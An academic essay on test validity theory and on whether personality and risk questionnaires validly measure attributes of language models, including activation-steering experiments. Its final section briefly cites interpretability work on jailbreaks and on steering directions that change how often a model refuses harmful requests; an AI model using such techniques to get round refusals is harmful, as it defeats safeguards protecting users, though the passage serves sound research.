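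Suppose a school admits pupils to an advanced science class if they score at least 60 on an exam meant to measure their knowledge of science. One girl knows enough to score 70, but she is still learning the language of the exam. She loses 15 points because of the long questions and is rejected with a score of 55. When a teacher gives her an equivalent exam in her first language, she scores 70. The exam's reading demands, which are irrelevant to knowledge of science, caused her rejection, so the rejection counts against the validity of interpreting her score as a measure of that knowledge.

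A boy in the same year also scores 55 and loses his place. He reads well, but his previous school had no chemistry teacher, and he scores 55 however the teacher words or presents the questions. He suffers the same harm, which may be just as unfair, but his score accurately reflects his knowledge of chemistry. By Messick's rule, his rejection is not evidence against interpreting the score as a measure of that knowledge. The school may still have good reason to admit him.

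The girl's case would change if the school interpreted the scores only as predictions of success in the advanced class, and the class required a lot of reading in the same language. Messick accepts that reading skill would then be relevant to the prediction. Her rejection can therefore count against one interpretation of the scores but not another.

Messick still considered the boy's rejection relevant to validation. In his 1989 chapter, he wrote that anyone evaluating a testing programme should consider all its effects, including those that follow from valid scores. He called this the functional worth of the testing and treated it as an aspect of validating test use. So the boy's rejection doesn't undermine the interpretation of his score, but it matters to whether the school should select pupils this way. Critics who say Messick treated every bad outcome as a sign of invalidity have missed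 his rule, but those who say he mixed measurement with policy have a better case.

Messick adds in *Test Validity* (1998) that test makers usually know little about the faults in their tests or consider them too small to matter. If one of these faults turns out to cause serious harm, they have to revise both the meaning they give the scores and the test's intended use. Harm can thus alert researchers to a fault they had overlooked or make a known fault unacceptable. A reading demand that lowers some pupils' scores by two points hardly matters in a classroom quiz, but it does matter if two points decide who goes to university.

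### Kane's argument and the *Standards*

Messick's framework is so broad that people who have to validate an actual test may not know where to begin. Kane's solution, first published in 1992, is to write out the intended interpretation and use as an argument and then check its steps. For the placement test, the argument might run as follows:

1. The marking scheme turns each student's answers into a correct score.
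2. The score on these problems shows how the student would do on similar problems.
3. Performance on such problems shows whether the student has the algebra that calculus requires.
4. Students below the cut-off will do better if they take remedial algebra first.

Each step needs its own evidence. The college could compare two markers, give students a parallel set of problems, check the scores against later work in calculus, and compare similar students near the cut-off who took different courses. If any step fails, the argument fails, even if the evidence for the other steps is good. For example, students might learn less in a badly taught remedial course than they would have in calculus. The college should then stop using the test for placement, though it could still conclude from a low score that a student is weak in algebra.

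A more modest claim needs fewer steps. In *Validity evidence of the use of quantitative measures of students*, Ing, Kosko and colleagues (2024) describe a test of problem solving for sixth-grade pupils whose developers collected expert reviews, pupil interviews and statistical evidence. The developers warned users not to interpret the scores as general mathematics achievement, so they did not have to show that the test measured it. But people can also leave out an assumption because nobody thought to question it, as happened with the total score in Kane's example. Messick recommends using his six aspects to check for such gaps.

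The American profession's main guidelines are AERA's *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which the American Educational Research Association (AERA) publishes jointly with the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education. The current edition, from 2014, defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support interpretations of scores for the proposed uses of a test. It lists five sources of evidence:

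- test content, such as expert judgments of whether the questions match the construct;
- response processes, such as interviews about how people understood and answered the questions;
- internal structure, such as a factor analysis of the items;
- relations to other variables, such as correlations with another test or a later outcome;
- consequences of testing, such as changes in behaviour that nobody intended.

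The list is close to Messick's six aspects, except that generalizability has no separate heading. *Developing a validity testing plan for a patient-reported outcome measure* combines the list with Kane's approach, so that the intended interpretation and its assumptions determine which of the five sources researchers need. AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) names the people responsible for the new edition, which is in preparation.

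### Do consequences belong in validity?

Most psychologists agree that someone should study the effects of testing, but they disagree about whether these effects have anything to do with validity. In 1997, Mehrens gave the example of a man with a raised level of PSA, a protein in the blood that can indicate prostate cancer. Whether the reading accurately indicates cancer is a separate question from what happens to the man after treatment. Cizek (2015), in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, quotes this example with approval. He also quotes Borsboom and Mellenbergh, who wrote that validity cannot by itself justify using a test to select or place people. His list of dissenters also includes Lissitz and Samuelsen, who proposed a change in the terminology of validity in 2007.

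Cizek wants to separate what scores mean from whether anyone should use them for a given purpose. His main example is a biology exam that pupils must pass to finish high school. Evidence that the questions match the biology curriculum supports interpreting the scores as knowledge of biology, but doesn't settle whether a state should refuse diplomas to pupils who fail. If the requirement led more pupils to stay in school, that benefit would not show that the exam measures biology. Cizek concludes that the two kinds of evidence cannot be combined, and says that nobody has ever produced the integrated judgment Messick described.

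The biology exam shows that evidence for one conclusion can't make up for missing evidence for the other, but the two can still be investigated together. Cizek himself says that a test use is justified only if the scores have the intended meaning, so anyone who decides to use the exam needs both conclusions. Kane's approach treats them as steps in one argument, where strong evidence for one step can't make up for weak evidence for another.

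Much of the remaining dispute is about the word "validity". Kane accepted that the profession could put test use under a heading other than validity, but warned that it would then have to rewrite much of its standard advice. Cizek replied that astronomers also had to rewrite their textbooks after Copernicus.

Some of the dispute is about facts, because consequences can sometimes reveal what a test measures. Cizek describes an experiment that Robert Guion reported in 1980, in which men and women packed golf balls from an assembly line. The line was so close to them that the men, who had longer arms on average, were too cramped to work quickly, and more men than women failed. Although the women did pack faster under those conditions, the difference in failures showed that arm length was affecting scores meant to measure packing speed. Messick's rule leads to the same conclusion, since the men's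 failures came from construct-irrelevant variance. Cizek accepts the example but considers such cases rare.

Teaching to the test suggests that use may affect the meaning of scores more often than he thinks. If a state rewards schools for high mathematics scores, teachers may spend more time on the kinds of question that appear in the exam and less on the rest of mathematics. Scores then rise by more than pupils' knowledge does. The questions haven't changed, but a score of 70 no longer means what it meant before the rewards. Anita Hubley and Bruno Zumbo, who defend the unified view, use a similar example to argue that the effects of legitimate testing feed back into the meaning of scores. This is a good reply to the claim that use seldom affects meaning, but it doesn't show that harm itself affects meaning, because the scores would change in the same way if everyone were happy with the results.

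Hubley and Zumbo also think many critics confuse consequences with misuse. If a company used a reading test to judge honesty, Messick would attribute the harm to misuse and leave it out of validation. He was interested in the unexpected effects of legitimate use. Hubley and Zumbo would simplify his matrix by moving consequences into the evidence row, because a separate row had made consequences look like a separate kind of validity. Messick rejected the phrase "consequential validity" for this reason, though later writers often attribute it to him.

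Another defence is that meaning and use were never separate. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, holds that the definition in the *Standards* expresses one idea, the interpretation of scores for a use. Messick adds that values were already part of validity, in the choice of what to measure and what to call it, and that he only wanted people to discuss them openly. Cizek agrees that values affect every stage of testing, but he doesn't think this makes a judgment about meaning the same as a decision about use.

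Some defenders go further than Messick. *Validity in the Next Era of Assessment*, a paper on medical education, cites Cook and Lineberry's view that consequences are ultimately the most important evidence of validity. They compare an assessment with a diagnostic test, whose value depends on what it does for patients and hospitals, however accurate it is. Mehrens made nearly the same comparison and drew the opposite conclusion. Both sides are right about the medicine, since an accurate blood test may not be worth ordering if the treatment that follows does more harm than good. But that harm would give doctors no reason to call the test's readings wrong. The comparison supports studying consequences before adopting a test, but gives no reason to count them as evidence of what the test measures.

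The choice of words could still affect what people study. *On Consequential Validity*, an editorial in the *European Journal of Psychological Assessment*, suggests that test developers neglect consequences because they define a test too narrowly, as a set of items. It describes a consultant who sets up a hiring system using tests that predict job performance well. A year later, the managers' decisions turn out to be much less accurate than the consultant expected from the tests' correlations, perhaps because the managers misread or ignored the reports. If the reports and the managers' training are part of the test, its developers have to deal with this problem. Cizek would treat it as part of justifying the test's use, for which he also proposes evidence about costs, alternatives and fairness. He wants researchers to give this work as much attention as the meaning of scores.

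### How often researchers examine consequences

Consequences have been an official source of validity evidence since the 1999 edition of the *Standards*, but researchers seldom examine them. *A Scoping Review of Assessments in Undergraduate Medical Education* (Song, Cleaves and colleagues, 2025) covered 218 studies of how medical schools assess their students. Ing and colleagues looked for evidence about 192 measures that researchers had used with pupils in elementary mathematics, searching several articles for each measure where they could.

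| Source of evidence | Medical education, share of studies | Elementary mathematics, share of measures |
|---|---|---|
| Content | 15% | 33% |
| Response processes | 11% | 10% |
| Internal structure | 47% | 41% |
| Relations to other variables | 62% | 36% |
| Consequences | 5% | 6% |

Neither team judged the quality of the evidence, so these figures show only how often researchers reported any. The 6% for mathematics may be too high, because Ing and colleagues counted analyses of differential item functioning as evidence of consequences. Such an analysis tests whether an item is harder for one group than for another at the same level of the attribute, and researchers can do it without finding out what happened to anyone after the test.

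Evidence about response processes was neglected almost as much as evidence about consequences, although it is much less controversial and is the evidence that both Messick and Borsboom value most. Doubts about whether consequences belong in validity therefore can't fully explain the neglect. Both kinds of evidence require researchers to interview respondents or follow them up, whereas researchers can calculate correlations and run factor analyses on scores they already have.

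Cizek took similar results in an earlier review as a sign that test developers reject consequences as validity evidence. Hubley and Zumbo thought it more likely that most developers had never heard of Messick's account or had misunderstood it. Another reason is that about half of the measures in the mathematics review appeared in only one study and may never have affected pupils in ways researchers could follow. But even among the measures intended for wide use, only 10% had any evidence of consequences.

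## What could the measured attribute be in a language model?

A person's score on an extraversion questionnaire is about that person, but a language model's score could be about the model's weights, the assistant character its developers trained, a persona from the prompt, or a single conversation. Researchers must decide which of these is supposed to have the attribute before they can check Borsboom's first condition, that the attribute exists. Messick's view requires the same decision, because an interpretation of a score has to be about something.

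### Four possible bearers

The weights are the obvious candidate because they stay the same between conversations. Some philosophers identify a model with its architecture and weights, and treat the prompt and the sampling rule as test conditions. They consider this largely a convention, and suggest that anything researchers hold fixed in every test might as well count as part of the model. The choice affects how to read personality scores. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025), in *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models*, gave six models the Big Five Inventory-2 at several temperatures, and neuroticism and extraversion scores shifted. If temperature is a test condition, the shift is like a person answering differently in a noisy room. But if a company always runs its chatbot at one temperature, its users have little reason to separate the setting from the chatbot.

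The same weights can also produce the lines of a shy poet or a loud salesman, so it is hard to say how extraverted the weights are. A narrower candidate is the assistant character, the manner of answering that fine-tuning makes the default when the prompt doesn't specify another. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) compared six small models with their fine-tuned versions and found more stable and coherent trait profiles in the fine-tuned versions. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, found that such training also moved Big Five scores towards socially desirable traits. Both results are consistent with the idea that developers create a character and the questionnaire measures it, but also with the idea that fine-tuning only teaches the models a polite way to fill in questionnaires.

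A persona exists only as long as the prompt that describes it. If a researcher tells a model to answer as an introvert and it scores low on extraversion, the score shows that the model followed the instruction, which did not change its weights.

A single conversation can have consistent features of its own, because the model's earlier answers are part of the text it continues. If the model happens to agree early on that it is talkative, it may then agree that it is sociable, because that continues the text more plausibly. In the next conversation, its first answer might be different and the rest might follow it. Lin attributes consistency within a conversation to the way models generate text, and does not regard it as evidence of an underlying construct.

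### Dispositions, circuits and representations

The attribute might be a behavioural disposition, a tendency to act in a certain way across many situations. An extraverted chatbot, for example, might start small talk and ask users about their weekend. Researchers can observe such behaviour fairly easily. But if the disposition is just an average of everything the model does, including its questionnaire answers, it cannot cause those answers, just as Donald Duck's average aggressiveness could not cause his. The causal-realist view needs something in the model that produces both the small talk and the answers. The results of Kocielnik and colleagues show little sign of such a shared source. When they assigned personas to the models, the Big Five scales had average alphas of .79 to .86, about as high as in people, but the scores correlated with behaviour at only .06 or .07.

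The attribute might instead be something in the activations, such as a direction, which is a pattern that can be present to a greater or lesser degree, or a circuit, which is a group of connected units that carry out a computation together. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a capability as either reliable behaviour over a stated set of inputs or the presence of a suitable circuit, whether or not it is active. In the second sense, a model could have the capability for addition while discussing roses. Locating the attribute in the activations suits the causal-realist view well, because researchers can in principle find a circuit or direction and change it, as experiments with steering directions try to do. But being extraverted is partly a matter of how often one acts that way, and we can't tell from a circuit's presence how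 often it is active.

A third possibility is that the model represents extraversion without being extraverted. To continue a novel, it has to predict what an outgoing character would say. If a prompt describes an outgoing woman, the model's activations may represent her as outgoing, which leads the model to agree with the statement "I like parties." Variation in the representation then causes variation in the score, so both of Borsboom's conditions hold, but the attribute being measured is the extraversion of the character the model is writing.

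Researchers could look for the same activations when the model describes a user's talkative neighbour. If they found them, raising these activations and seeing a higher extraversion score would not show whose extraversion had increased. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) is more optimistic than most recent work and reports coherent, fairly stable profiles, but it notes that these profiles may reflect common patterns of language.

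### What a model can do and what it tends to do

The philosophers who identify a model with its weights also define capability. They hold that a model can do a task if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at that task. In their example, a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for 23 + 34. The model returns 57, which is correct, but this is no evidence that it can add. If it were adding, changing 34 to 35 would change the output, while replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" would not. A model that is only following the instruction returns 57 in both cases.

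The same pair of checks works for a questionnaire. Reversing the meaning of an item should change the answer, and reversing the order of the options should not. The models in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* often failed the second check. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* that some early chatbots did badly on the first check. They subtracted each respondent's average disagreement with items worded against a trait from the average agreement with items worded for it. The result is near zero for the average person and 4 for someone who strongly agrees with everything. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored about 1.5. GPT-4 scored 0.6, higher than 89% of a sample of about a million people.

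Passing both checks would still not establish a personality trait. To have a capability, a model needs to succeed only under some conditions. With a suitable prompt, a model may answer very convincingly as an introvert, but that would not show that it is introverted. Anyone claiming that it is must say under which conditions the introversion should appear and why those conditions are normal for the model.

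### What varies between respondents

Borsboom's second condition concerns variation in the attribute, so it also matters what researchers count as a respondent. They have several options:

| What varies | What stays the same | What differences in scores could reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Separately trained models | Questionnaire and prompt | Anything that differs in their design and training, including habits of answering |
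| Fine-tuned copies of one model | Original weights and prompt | What the extra training changed |
| Personas | Weights | The descriptions in the prompts and how the model acts on them |
| Repeated samples | Weights and opening prompt | Chance draws, and their effect on later answers |

None of these groups is much like a random sample of people. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, mention a public leaderboard with about 4,500 models, many of which derive from a very small number of originals. They ask what a representative sample of such a population would be. Lin thinks a language model is neither an individual participant nor a population of independently varying individuals. An analysis that treats a thousand answers from one model as a thousand participants will therefore give confidence intervals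 that are far too narrow.

### GPT-4 and the "inventive" item

The comparison that Sühr and colleagues made between people and GPT-4 depends heavily on this choice. The "inventive" item loaded .60 on open-mindedness in people but only .25 in 100 runs of GPT-4, and they concluded that it is not measurement invariant. Written formally, invariance requires that

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

where F is the distribution of answers X, y is a level of the attribute ξ, and g is a group, here people or runs of GPT-4.

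All 100 runs used the same weights and the same opening prompt, with the temperature at 1.0. If open-mindedness belongs to the weights or to the assistant character, every run had the same amount of it, so differences between the runs can't reflect it. Similarly, a metre stick's readings can't correlate with length when all the rods are equally long. The analysis excluded the eighteen items that GPT-4 always answered the same way, although a constant answer might indicate a strong disposition.

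The runs differed in which tokens the software randomly drew. Each run kept the earlier questions and answers in the prompt, so a chance answer to one item could influence the next. If each item had been asked in a new conversation, the answers would have been statistically independent, and any components in the data would have been due to chance in sampling. The GPT-4 loadings therefore describe how conversations with the same beginning diverge.

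A lower loading also doesn't prove that the item works differently. Simplify the human result to one dimension, so that the answer is 0.6 times open-mindedness plus error with a variance of 0.64. Now take a group for whom the item works in exactly the same way, but whose open-mindedness has a standard deviation of s, where people's is 1. The standardised loading in that group is

0.6s / √(0.36s² + 0.64)

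This equals .25 when s is about 0.34. So if the runs differed in open-mindedness about a third as much as people do, GPT-4's loading would be .25 even with perfect measurement invariance.

The loading on conscientiousness also changed, from .04 to −.21, and a narrower range would not explain the change of sign. But with 100 runs, the sampling error in a loading is roughly .10 or more. The five components in GPT-4's data also may not be the human dimensions, because Sühr and colleagues named each component after the trait whose items loaded on it most heavily.

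Sühr and colleagues' 2023 experiments are better evidence against using the human scoring key. They found that answers without personas varied too little for factor analysis, even at higher temperatures, so they gave the models short descriptions to imitate, such as a person who loves to hike, or fixed the first answer and let the model continue. The items did not group cleanly into five dimensions in any of these settings, for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Llama 2. The personas did vary, so a lack of variation can't explain this result. But it concerns how three old models portrayed other people, and is weak evidence about any personality of their own.

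### Later comparisons between models

More recent studies compare many different models, which is closer to comparing people. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a Big Five questionnaire with 300 items. Each model counted as one respondent, and the temperature was zero where the software allowed a choice. They separated the trait from any habit of choosing one end of the scale:

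Xᵢⱼ = m + kⱼ(θᵢ − m) + bᵢ + εᵢⱼ

Here Xᵢⱼ is respondent i's answer to item j, m is the midpoint of the scale, θᵢ is the trait and bᵢ is the habit, which they call response bias. The sign kⱼ is +1 for an item such as "I worry about things" and −1 for a reversed item such as "I keep my cool". A respondent's average answer is then θ + b on ordinary items and 2m − θ + b on reversed ones. The trait moves the two averages in opposite directions, while the bias moves them in the same direction, so their covariance across respondents is

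σ²_b − σ²_θ

For neuroticism, the two averages correlated at −.82 in 20,993 people and +.68 in the 56 models. The share of variation due to bias is (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is this correlation, which gives 9% for people and 84% for models. Across all five traits, the shares were 9–16% for people and 81–90% for models.

One real attribute that affects these models' scores seems to be a preference for high or low options. Meyer and colleagues found that this bias was fairly stable within each model, at least on similar kinds of test. By Borsboom's definition, a questionnaire without reversed items would be a valid test of this bias, whatever trait its title names. Some models preferred the low end, so the bias isn't simply a habit of agreeing. It was weaker in the ten commercial models, which included versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, than in the 46 open ones, but ten is too few for firm conclusions.

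Zierahn and colleagues tested 244 models from 49 families and attributed only 3% of the variation in Big Five scores to differences between models. Four of the five dimensions correlated with one another at .92 or higher, so the questionnaire barely distinguished those four dimensions.

Questions written for chatbots give a clearer structure. Contreras averaged each model's repeated answers, which removes most of the sampling noise, and found five factors across 25 models that matched those from the unaveraged data at .99 or better on an index where 1 means identical. The factors depended partly on which models were included, since the match for the verbosity factor fell to .61 without OpenAI's four models. Models can therefore differ consistently along some dimensions, but a scale's name may still be wrong, as with the guardedness scale from the same instrument.

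### The charge of an ontological error

Sühr and colleagues think that people who report a chatbot's extraversion make an ontological error, an error about what exists. Similarly, a heart rate monitor attached to a robot arm may display a number, but the robot has no pulse. The paper defines the error as treating scores from a test calibrated on people as measures of the same trait in a model, without validating the test again for models. The item parameters may not carry over to models, and the concept of the trait itself comes from observing people, who have bodies and live in societies.

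A "human-like" average is also poor evidence, because a model could get one without its answers depending on the questions. Suppose half the items on a five-point scale are reversed and a model always answers "agree a little", which scores 4 on a regular item and 2 on a reversed one. Its average is 3. In one reference sample, human averages on the Big Five ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so a model that averaged 3 on every trait could have an ordinary human profile.

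We know that a robot arm has no pulse because we know how engineers build one. Nobody has comparable knowledge about extraversion in a chatbot, so the comparison with the robot assumes too much. Sühr and colleagues accept that nobody can prove that models lack personality. The error they define is a failure to gather evidence, which Borsboom would call a failure of validation. That failure is reason enough to stop comparing chatbots' scores with people's, but it does not show that chatbots lack the attribute.

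Their point about the origin of the trait is harder to answer. In *LLMs Aren't Human*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) found that models' responses fully met none of six defining characteristics of personality. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, models often marked items as not applicable, especially those about feelings, personal history or social life. Developers may have trained them to respond this way, so these responses aren't evidence of self-knowledge. But they raise the question of what a numerical answer to such an item would mean.

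Showing that an attribute exists can take a long time even in people. Sühr and colleagues give the example of working memory, which psychologists proposed in 1974 and then spent decades distinguishing from short-term memory. They expect researchers to have an advantage with language models because researchers can intervene on the models directly.

### Lin's computational analogues

Human anxiety presupposes an experience of time, a lasting self and a body that threats can harm, and nobody has established that language models have these. Lin therefore proposes replacing human constructs with computational analogues, rather than asking whether models have the human attribute. An analogue keeps the construct's explanatory role without assuming that the mechanism is human. For anxiety, it might consist of more expressions of uncertainty, more negative language and more hesitation. For conscientiousness,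 it might be systematic, well-organised answers that keep to a goal, and for introspection, it would be a capacity to monitor, control and accurately report the model's own activations.

The first two examples don't yet do what Lin wants. Anxiety helps explain why a person hesitates and expects the worst. If the analogue is just the hesitation and the negative language, it can't explain them, and a score for it would be a composite like socioeconomic status. A causal realist would also want evidence that some state of the model produces all three signs. A follower of Messick could accept the composite as a description of the model's style, as long as nobody interpreted it as distress. The introspection example is better because it specifies a relation between activations and reports, which researchers can test by changing the activations and seeing whether the reports change accordingly.

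Willingness to take risks may be a more promising case, since it has a fairly clear explanatory role. In a language model, it would be a state that makes the model favour gambles over safe options, whatever the options' labels or positions. Meyer and colleagues used questionnaires and choice tasks to look for consistent differences in risk-taking between 56 models. On tests with few or no reversed items, the models' answers seemed very consistent, with alphas of .85 to .96. When about half the items were reversed, or the risky option came first about half the time, the average correlation between items fell to nearly zero. The models therefore didn't differ consistently in risk-taking on these tests, though they might all have had a similar level of it.

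## When does an intervention count as evidence of validity, and can people be tested this way?

If 56 language models are about equally willing to take risks, comparing their scores can't show whether a test measures that willingness. A researcher could instead make one model more willing to take risks and see whether its score rises. Sühr and colleagues think such interventions give machine-learning researchers a "unique advantage" over cognitive scientists. These researchers can change a model's parameters, training data or context and check whether its scores change as their theory predicts. They can also repeat tests without effects of memory or practice, and use tests far longer than any person would sit through.

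Sühr and colleagues recommend some interventions that change the test, such as reordering the answer options. Psychologists can do this with people too. If the score changes, something irrelevant affects it, but a score that stays the same may still have nothing to do with the attribute the test is meant to measure. To show that an attribute affects a score, researchers have to change the attribute and keep the test the same.

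### Experiments that change people

Cronbach, Meehl and Messick all favoured experimental evidence of validity, but few psychologists have collected it. Krumm, Hüffmeier and Lievens (2024) note in *Experimental Test Validation* that the vast majority of validation studies still rely on correlations.

Robert Bornstein proposes doing more experiments as part of his process-focused model of validity. Researchers first state which psychological processes a test should set off, then manipulate something that should strengthen or weaken the relation between scores and an outcome. For example, they might tell half the respondents that an employer will see their answers to an extraversion questionnaire. If the scores then predict sociable behaviour less well in that half, concern about making a good impression probably affects the answers.

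Moods are the easiest attributes to change. A psychologist can show a sad film to a randomly chosen half of a group and a dull one to the other half, then give everyone a questionnaire about sadness. Because the halves were chosen at random, a large difference in scores must come from the films. But the sad film may also have made people tired, and some may have guessed the purpose and reported a sadness they didn't feel. The experiment supports the questionnaire's validity only if the film raised the scores by making people sad.

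Eronen and Bringmann (2021), in *The Theory Crisis in Psychology*, write that a good drug trial needs random assignment and a pill with no other ingredient that affects recovery. Those conditions are enough to show that the drug works. A psychologist who gives people a sedative to validate an anxiety questionnaire also needs to know whether scores fell because anxiety did, since they might fall only because drowsy people report fewer worries. Therapy can also mislead, because patients may learn to describe the same feelings differently.

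Psychologists can also change personality traits to some extent. In a trial that Stieger and colleagues published in 2021, 1,523 people chose a trait they wanted to change and used a coaching app for three months. Those who wanted more of a trait reported an increase of about half a standard deviation, and their friends, relatives and partners reported an increase of about a third of a standard deviation. Those who wanted less of a trait reported a similar decrease, but the observers' ratings did not change significantly. The increases are fairly good evidence that the questionnaire responds to personality, unless the observers knew which change to expect. The reported decreases may partly reflect what people hoped had happened.

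People can therefore be tested by intervention, but the interventions are crude. Eronen and Bringmann call them "fat-handed", meaning that they change several psychological variables at once. For instance, nobody can make people feel less in control without also affecting their motivation, attention or anxiety. Their main example is ego depletion, the theory that self-control draws on a limited resource. In a typical experiment, people resist a plate of cookies and then work on a difficult puzzle. If they do badly, they may have run out of self-control, but they may also be annoyed. Another popular task meant to deplete self-control was crossing out letters according to complicated rules, but a later study found no evidence that this affected self-control. When many laboratories repeated an ego-depletion experiment together, the average effect was 0.04 of a standard deviation.

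### What researchers can do only with a model

A trial with people compares different people, so it usually shows only an average effect. An average rise of 0.3 points could mean that scores rose by 1.0 for half of the participants and fell by 0.4 for the other half. With a language model, a researcher can change one of two identical copies, run both on the same prompt, and observe the effect on that model.

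A trial needs about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² ≈ 392 people in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. A researcher with direct access to a model can measure the effect on an item very precisely without sampling any answers, by reading the probability of every answer option with and without the change. The researcher still has to sample items and wordings, because an effect on one phrasing may not extend to others.

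Researchers can completely undo most changes to a model, and they can also control the dose. In activation steering, they replace the activations h at some layer with h + αv, where v is the steering direction and α is its strength, and they can set α to exactly 0.5, 1 or −1. By contrast, two people who watch the same sad film may end up feeling very different amounts of sadness. Doubling α doubles the vector added to the activations, but nobody knows in advance whether it also doubles the model's willingness to take risks.

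The most useful new possibility is making the same internal change during two tests. A researcher can add a vector while the model fills in a questionnaire about risk, then add the same vector in a separate conversation where the model chooses between gambles. If the questionnaire measures a common cause of the answers, increasing that cause should change the answers in proportion to the items' loadings, so answers to three items with loadings of .8, .6 and .4 should change in the ratio 4:3:2. If all three change equally, either the loadings are wrong for this model or the vector changes something other than that cause. The closest human equivalent is giving people a drug before two tests, but the drug may wear off between them, and people remember the first test during the second.

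Outside researchers can steer only models whose weights they can download, because steering requires access to the activations. With most commercial chatbots, they can change the prompt and sometimes pay for fine-tuning. The advantage is therefore smaller when they study the chatbots most people use.

### Five conditions

None of this guarantees that the researcher has changed the right thing. Suppose someone adds a direction labelled "willingness to take risks" and the score on a risk questionnaire rises. This is strong evidence that the questionnaire measures the attribute, and that its ordinary scores reflect it, if five conditions hold:

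1. The intervention changes willingness to take risks, as shown by something other than the questionnaire.
2. It reaches the score only through that willingness.
3. It leaves other attributes alone.
4. Larger doses have larger effects.
5. Ordinary variation in scores also runs through willingness to take risks.

Without independent evidence that the attribute has changed, the argument is circular. If the riskiest option always comes last, a direction that makes the model favour the last option will raise the score, and the researcher may conclude that it increases risk-taking. A better check would be a game in which the model divides money between a safe and a risky investment, or ratings of the financial advice it gives. These checks are also tests and might be invalid, so it helps to use several that have little in common. A preference for the last option is unlikely to affect a game, a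 questionnaire and a page of advice in the same way.

A change can also bypass the attribute on its way to the score. A model fine-tuned on a thousand sentences like "I enjoy taking chances" may learn to agree with similar statements and still choose the safe option whenever it has a choice. Steering might change the model's preference for high or low options, to which Meyer and colleagues traced most of the variation in models' Big Five answers. Reversed items can reveal this. Suppose that, before any reverse scoring, the average answer rises by 0.9 points on ordinary items and by 0.5 on reversed ones. If T is the change due to the trait and B the change due to the preference for high options, then

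T + B = 0.9

−T + B = 0.5

so T = 0.2 and B = 0.7. A questionnaire with only ordinary items would have credited the whole 0.9 to the trait.

An intervention must leave other attributes alone, except where they change because the target attribute changed. If a model becomes more willing to take risks, it may mention possible losses less often in its advice. That is a consequence of the change, and preventing it would distort the experiment. If the same vector also makes the model ruder, that is probably a side effect. Researchers need a theory of what the attribute does to tell consequences from side effects, so even a causal realist has some use for a nomological network.

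Borsboom's definition doesn't require larger doses to have larger effects, since a difference between any two levels of the attribute is enough. Checking for this pattern is still useful, because a score that rises at α = 1 and falls at α = 2 may mean that the larger dose has damaged the model's ability to answer. But an average score that is already 4.8 on a five-point scale can't rise much further, however much the attribute increases. A smooth rise with the dose doesn't rule out side effects either, because a larger dose usually increases them too.

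### Effects that ordinary scores don't reflect

Alcohol slows people's reactions, so a reaction-time test responds to the amount of alcohol in the blood. Among sober drivers, though, differences in reaction time come from age, tiredness and practice. Giving drivers alcohol would show that it affects their scores, but not why one sober driver is faster than another.

The same can happen with a steering direction. Imagine a risk questionnaire that a model answers under many different wordings of the instructions, with an average score of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 0.8. Adding the direction raises every score by one point. The researcher then removes the direction's natural variation by holding the activation along it at its usual average in every run. Write the score as

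X = λD + U

where D is the activation along the direction and U is everything else that affects the score. If D and U are independent, the variance of the scores is λ²Var(D) + Var(U). The table compares a direction that carries half of the natural variance with one that carries none.

| What the researcher does | Average score | Standard deviation, if the direction carries half the variance | Standard deviation, if it carries none |
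|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Adds the direction | 4.0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Holds the direction at its average | 3.0 | 0.57 | 0.80 |

Adding the direction has the same effect in both cases, so only the last row shows whether the direction contributed to the original differences. If the spread stays at 0.80, the researcher has found a way to change the score but has not explained why it varied.

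Borsboom could still call the questionnaire valid for the attribute. In Higgins and colleagues' terms, it would have validity potential, but these scores would have no realised validity for the attribute. Someone who wants to know what a model's ordinary scores mean needs realised validity.

An unchanged spread is inconclusive, however, because the model may carry the same information along a second direction that still affects the answers when the first is fixed. Researchers should therefore use tasks other than the questionnaire to check whether the attribute itself still varies after fixing the direction.

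### What observations, interventions and counterfactuals support

Researchers who study the internals of language models often fail to separate these questions. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, separate them using Judea Pearl's distinction between observations, interventions and counterfactuals. A counterfactual states what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Their example is refusal, when a model declines a harmful request. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to give the harmful answer anyway.

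| Finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Certain activations go together with refusals | These activations predict refusal | Whether this part of the model produces refusals |
| Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | Changes here affect refusal under the conditions tested | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether the effect extends to new jailbreaks |
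| On one jailbroken prompt, a certain change would have led to a refusal | The change would have worked in that case | Whether it would work on other prompts |

Accurately predicting questionnaire scores from activations provides only observational evidence. An earlier layer might contain some other feature that affects both the activations and the scores. Steering is an intervention, but Joshi and colleagues argue that it identifies only a "control handle", a way to change the behaviour. To claim that the steering direction corresponds to a variable the model itself uses, researchers need further evidence, such as the direction having the same effect in unfamiliar situations. Joshi and colleagues also distinguish sufficiency from necessity. Adding a direction may be sufficient to change an answer even though the model normally arrives at that answer in another way.

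Joshi and colleagues consider most counterfactual claims about models unverifiable without further controls. A claim about the effect of adding a vector is easy to check, because anyone with access to the weights can rerun the same prompt with the vector added and see whether the answer changes. Psychologists can't do this with a person. A claim that the answer would have changed if the model had been more cautious is much harder to check, because that depends on which internal change would count as more caution and what should stay fixed.

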